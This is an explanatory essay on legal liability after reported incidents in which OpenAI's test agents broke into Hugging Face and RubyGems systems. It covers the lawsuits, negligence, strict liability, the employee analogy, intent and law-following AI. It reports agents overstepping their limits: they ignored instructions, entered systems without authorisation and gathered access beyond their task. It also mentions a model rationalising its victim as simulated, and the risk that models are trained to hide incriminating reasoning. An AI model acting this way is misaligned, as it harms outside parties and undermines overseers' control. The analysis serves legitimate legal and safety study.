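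Public officials have been more active. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, served the company with a subpoena.

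Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. It is using the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that break another law, in this case California's hacking statute. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

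Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes is probably true. The staff who let the test continue after the June alert may have been careless, but misjudging an alert is not wilful blindness. LASST would have a stronger case if somebody had left the monitors off to avoid knowing what the agents were doing, but no published evidence shows that.

LASST wants a court order against further break-ins, not money. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST claims a right to sue because it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

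California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader suit on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which roughly means unreasonably interfering with something the public shares, such as its safety. Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI intended to hack anyone. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

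The state is seeking a court order, the profits from the conduct and $2,500 for each violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000, a negligible sum for the company. If a court instead counted each misled user as a violation, a million users would bring the total to $2.5 billion. The court order could matter more than either sum because it could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

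OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) suggests that sharing a problem with the rest of the industry is a limited defence. In that case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. The court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

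### Carelessness

Negligence law doesn't require intent. A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. One well-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss.

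Suppose monitoring a hacking test costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a break-in from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and a break-in would cost outsiders $10 million. Monitoring prevents an expected loss of $400,000, so a developer who skips it is careless. If monitoring cost $500,000, skipping it would be reasonable.

OpenAI already had monitors for this kind of behaviour, so running them on the test would probably have cost little compared with the harm they might have prevented. This is a fairly strong argument that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, but the figures in the example are invented, and a court would need evidence of the real ones.

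OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Calo thinks a company in the first such case can point to the lack of legal precedent, but later defendants can't, because it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove foreseeability now. The complaints against OpenAI also list a May attack by its agents on RubyGems, a software repository. That would greatly weaken OpenAI's argument if its staff knew about the attack before July, but would hardly affect it otherwise.

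California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. OpenAI therefore can't answer LASST by saying that its agents acted on their own, but it can argue that it could not have known they would do this. Courts may find these two arguments hard to separate, since a system's autonomy is often the reason its maker failed to predict what it would do.

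AB 316 also doesn't give anyone a new right to sue. A negligence claim by Hugging Face would face a further obstacle, because US courts are often reluctant to compensate strangers to the defendant for purely financial losses. Hugging Face lost staff time and the secrecy of some data, but nobody was hurt and no property was physically damaged.

Negligence law gives developers a reason to take the precautions a court would expect, provided they can tell what those are. Standards for AI testing are still forming, so plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a company fell short. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks the opacity of AI systems is less of a barrier than it seems. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software. A court might draw a similar inference if an agent turns up on another company's servers during a supposedly isolated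 test.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved each decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. The advice is sensible, but it gives companies another proxy to optimise. Extensive records are easier to produce than a safe test, and a court that judges care by the records will reward a company for having them whether or not its test was safe.

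### Paying without fault

**Strict liability** is a duty to pay for harm regardless of fault. In the monitoring example, a developer's expected costs for one test would be as follows, assuming a careless developer pays for the whole loss.

| Rule | Without monitors | With monitors |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $50,000 |
| Negligence | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $150,000 |

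Both negligence and strict liability make it worth installing the monitors. They differ in who bears the remaining 1 per cent risk, which falls on outsiders under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that the choice of liability rule affects how often people do dangerous things, as well as how carefully they do them. If a test is worth $120,000 to the developer, the developer will run it under negligence and cancel it under strict liability. Cancelling is the better choice, because the test costs $150,000 when the expected harm to others is included.

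But suppose the public gains another $200,000 from learning what the model can do. The test is then well worth running, but under strict liability the developer still won't run it, because it pays for the harm and receives none of the public's benefit. This is a serious objection in the OpenAI case, because the test was meant to find out how dangerous the models were. Strict liability might also lead a developer to run fewer tests while releasing just as many models.

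US courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. An activity usually qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care. Testing hundreds of hacking agents with their safeguards off is uncommon, but the harm in July was not physical. The evidence that OpenAI was careless also weakens the case for strict liability, because it suggests that a careful company could have run the test safely.

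A paperclip maximiser would be a much better fit for strict liability, since no known precaution makes one safe. A maker who took every known precaution would owe nothing under negligence but would have to pay under strict liability. Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

Both rules fail if the harm is large enough. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of liability has no added effect above $10 billion. If the machine kills everyone, no one will be left to sue. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts address such risks by awarding punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse.

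Suppose a type of failure causes $10 million of harm 99 times in 100, and $100 billion of harm the other time. If the company could never pay for the largest failure, courts could add about $1 billion to the damages for each of the 99 smaller ones. Developers would then have a reason to prevent the disaster. The main difficulty is that US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that they should seldom reach ten times the actual loss, whereas here they would be about 100 times the loss. A judge would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that probability.

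### A feasible safer design

In many US states, a plaintiff who brings a product liability claim over a defective design must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the harm. The rule rewards developers who adopt safer designs once somebody has shown that they work. It could also discourage companies from looking for such designs, since a lawyer may later use a promising experiment as proof that a safer version was possible.

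OpenAI supplied some of this proof when it repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard safeguards and found the models far less likely to attack. But using those safeguards in the original test would have partly defeated its purpose, so better isolation and working monitors would have been a more realistic alternative. Product liability also generally concerns things that somebody has put on the market, and most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never sold.

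A plaintiff could also propose a design that limits optimisation, such as a quantiliser, but would have to show that the design was a practical way to do the same job and would have prevented the break-in. Nobody has yet shown this for a frontier hacking model.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, which is still an open question in many US courts. The directive covers software that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants don't have to prove fault, but they do have to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. Axios expects the directive to make compensation easier to obtain.

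The directive is better suited to a household robot that injures its owner than to an agent that attacks a stranger's business, and it would have helped Hugging Face very little even if it had applied in July. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data they don't use professionally. A company whose servers were broken into can't claim, and someone whose private data an intruder merely copied probably can't either.

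A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered businesses as well. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but in some cases courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. Hugging Face would have had little need for that presumption, since OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its agents did and why nobody stopped them. The presumption might have mattered much more to victims of a company that disclosed less, who now depend on each member state's ordinary negligence rules.

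### The agent as an employee

Weil also points out that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable for the break-in. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. Weil wrote in an opinion piece that eNCA quotes that the law currently treats the same conduct by an AI agent very differently.

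Applied to AI, this rule would be narrower than general strict liability. A developer would pay when an agent did something that would be wrongful if a person did it, but not for every accident. Developers would have a reason to train agents to behave as well as a conscientious employee, and couldn't avoid liability by showing that they had developed the agent carefully.

An employer can be liable even when the employee disobeyed instructions. For example, a delivery driver who speeds against company rules is still doing the employer's work. OpenAI's agents broke the instruction to use only the specified flaw, but most were still trying to pass the test, so a court that treated them as employees would probably hold OpenAI liable. The agents that abandoned their own problems to gather access for the group would be harder cases. Courts call it a "frolic" when an employee goes off on business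 of their own, and the employer usually isn't liable for the resulting harm. Applying that exception to AI would excuse developers when an agent strayed far enough from its task, which would include much of the harm that people fear most.

Comparing an AI agent to an employee also requires deciding who the employer is. In Australia, according to Axios, a user asked an AI agent to book a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user assigned the task, but the developer trained the agent and knows far more about how it behaves. Making the user pay would encourage people to give clearer instructions, though few would think to forbid hacking when booking a class. Making the developer pay puts the cost on the party that can most easily change the agent. Lior suggests that frontier labs are often best placed to bear the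 main responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy the models when their own choices add to the harm.

### Intent without a person

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) worry that laws built on intent could let people use AI to avoid liability. For example, a person who deliberately spreads a damaging lie may be liable for it, but a company whose program produces the same lie can say that nobody meant it. Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI programs by objective standards instead, and holding the people and companies that design, deploy and use them responsible. Such a standard might require reasonable care, or presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

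On the July facts, a court could compare the agents' conduct with that of a reasonable person who had the same information, without deciding whether the agents had minds. A reasonable security tester who thought an attack was probably unauthorised would have stopped to ask, and OpenAI would be liable for the agents' failure to do so. This approach would also remove one incentive for developers to make their systems more autonomous or harder to interpret, because doing so would not reduce their liability.

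An objective standard works well for compensation, but it is much harder to defend as a basis for prison. Many people think it is unjust to punish someone severely for a crime they didn't intend, and the intent requirement in the hacking Act protects ordinary users who stumble into the wrong system. It is also unclear what "reasonable" should mean for software, since human caution may be too low a standard for a program that can make thousands of attempts in a weekend.

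Gervais and Nay would keep the idea of intent, arguing in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can attribute it to an AI system's conduct without making the system a legal person. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP he doubts that courts are ready to find intent in anything that isn't human. But Gervais and Nay's proposal doesn't depend on consciousness, and courts already infer intent from people's conduct. OpenAI's agents looked for ways past each barrier and kept going when one route failed, so it would be odd to describe what they did as an accident.

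If a court also attributed that intent to OpenAI, the federal hacking Act might apply after all. A company could then be guilty of intentional hacking even though none of its staff intended it. American courts already convict companies of crimes that employees commit for the company's benefit, but in those cases at least one human had the guilty state of mind. If courts attributed an agent's intent to the company only in civil cases, they would avoid the most troubling results, and the victim would still be compensated.

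This approach could also distort what developers record. The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence of what they were trying to do, but if a sentence such as "arguably unauthorized" can cost a company millions, the company has a reason to train models not to write it, or to delete the transcripts early. The reasoning could also mislead a court. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that its victim was simulated, so a court that relied on its written reasoning might conclude that it had made an innocent mistake.

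A misdirected system can meet a legal test of intent without being hostile, if the harm is a means to its goal. The self-protecting dam controller has no ill will towards the villagers, but it floods the village on purpose. Criminal law would usually treat a person who did the same as intending the flood, because the flood was the chosen means. Lack of malice would not be a defence, though motive might affect the sentence. When the harm is only a side effect, courts would need to ask whether the system knew the harm was practically certain.

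### Duties for the agent itself

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or treating them as full legal persons. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break the law, even when a user or the developer tells them to. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", agents that commit crimes for their owners that a human employee might have refused to commit. Dictators and fraudsters have had to rely on other people's cooperation, and obedient AI agents would remove that limit.

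This proposal aims to prevent harm, whereas the liability rules mostly determine who pays afterwards. An agent that followed a duty not to enter other people's computers would have stopped when it realised the attack was probably unauthorised. Developers would have to show that their agents obey the law before using them in sensitive work, so they would invest in compliance even if they never expected to lose a lawsuit.

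A legal duty placed on software works only if the software complies, because an agent has no money to lose and the threat of prison may not deter it. Evidence of compliance is mixed. Mythos 5 mostly obeyed a direct ban on attacking, but OpenAI's agents ignored the instruction to use only the specified flaw.

Laws are also vague in places, conflict across borders and leave much to judgement. An agent could obey the wording of every statute and still defeat its purpose, as a clever tax adviser does. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal would therefore add a long and much-tested but still incomplete list of constraints to an agent's objective. The duty to obey the law would also have to work as an absolute prohibition, because an agent that weighed the penalty against its goal would break the law whenever enough paperclips were at stake.
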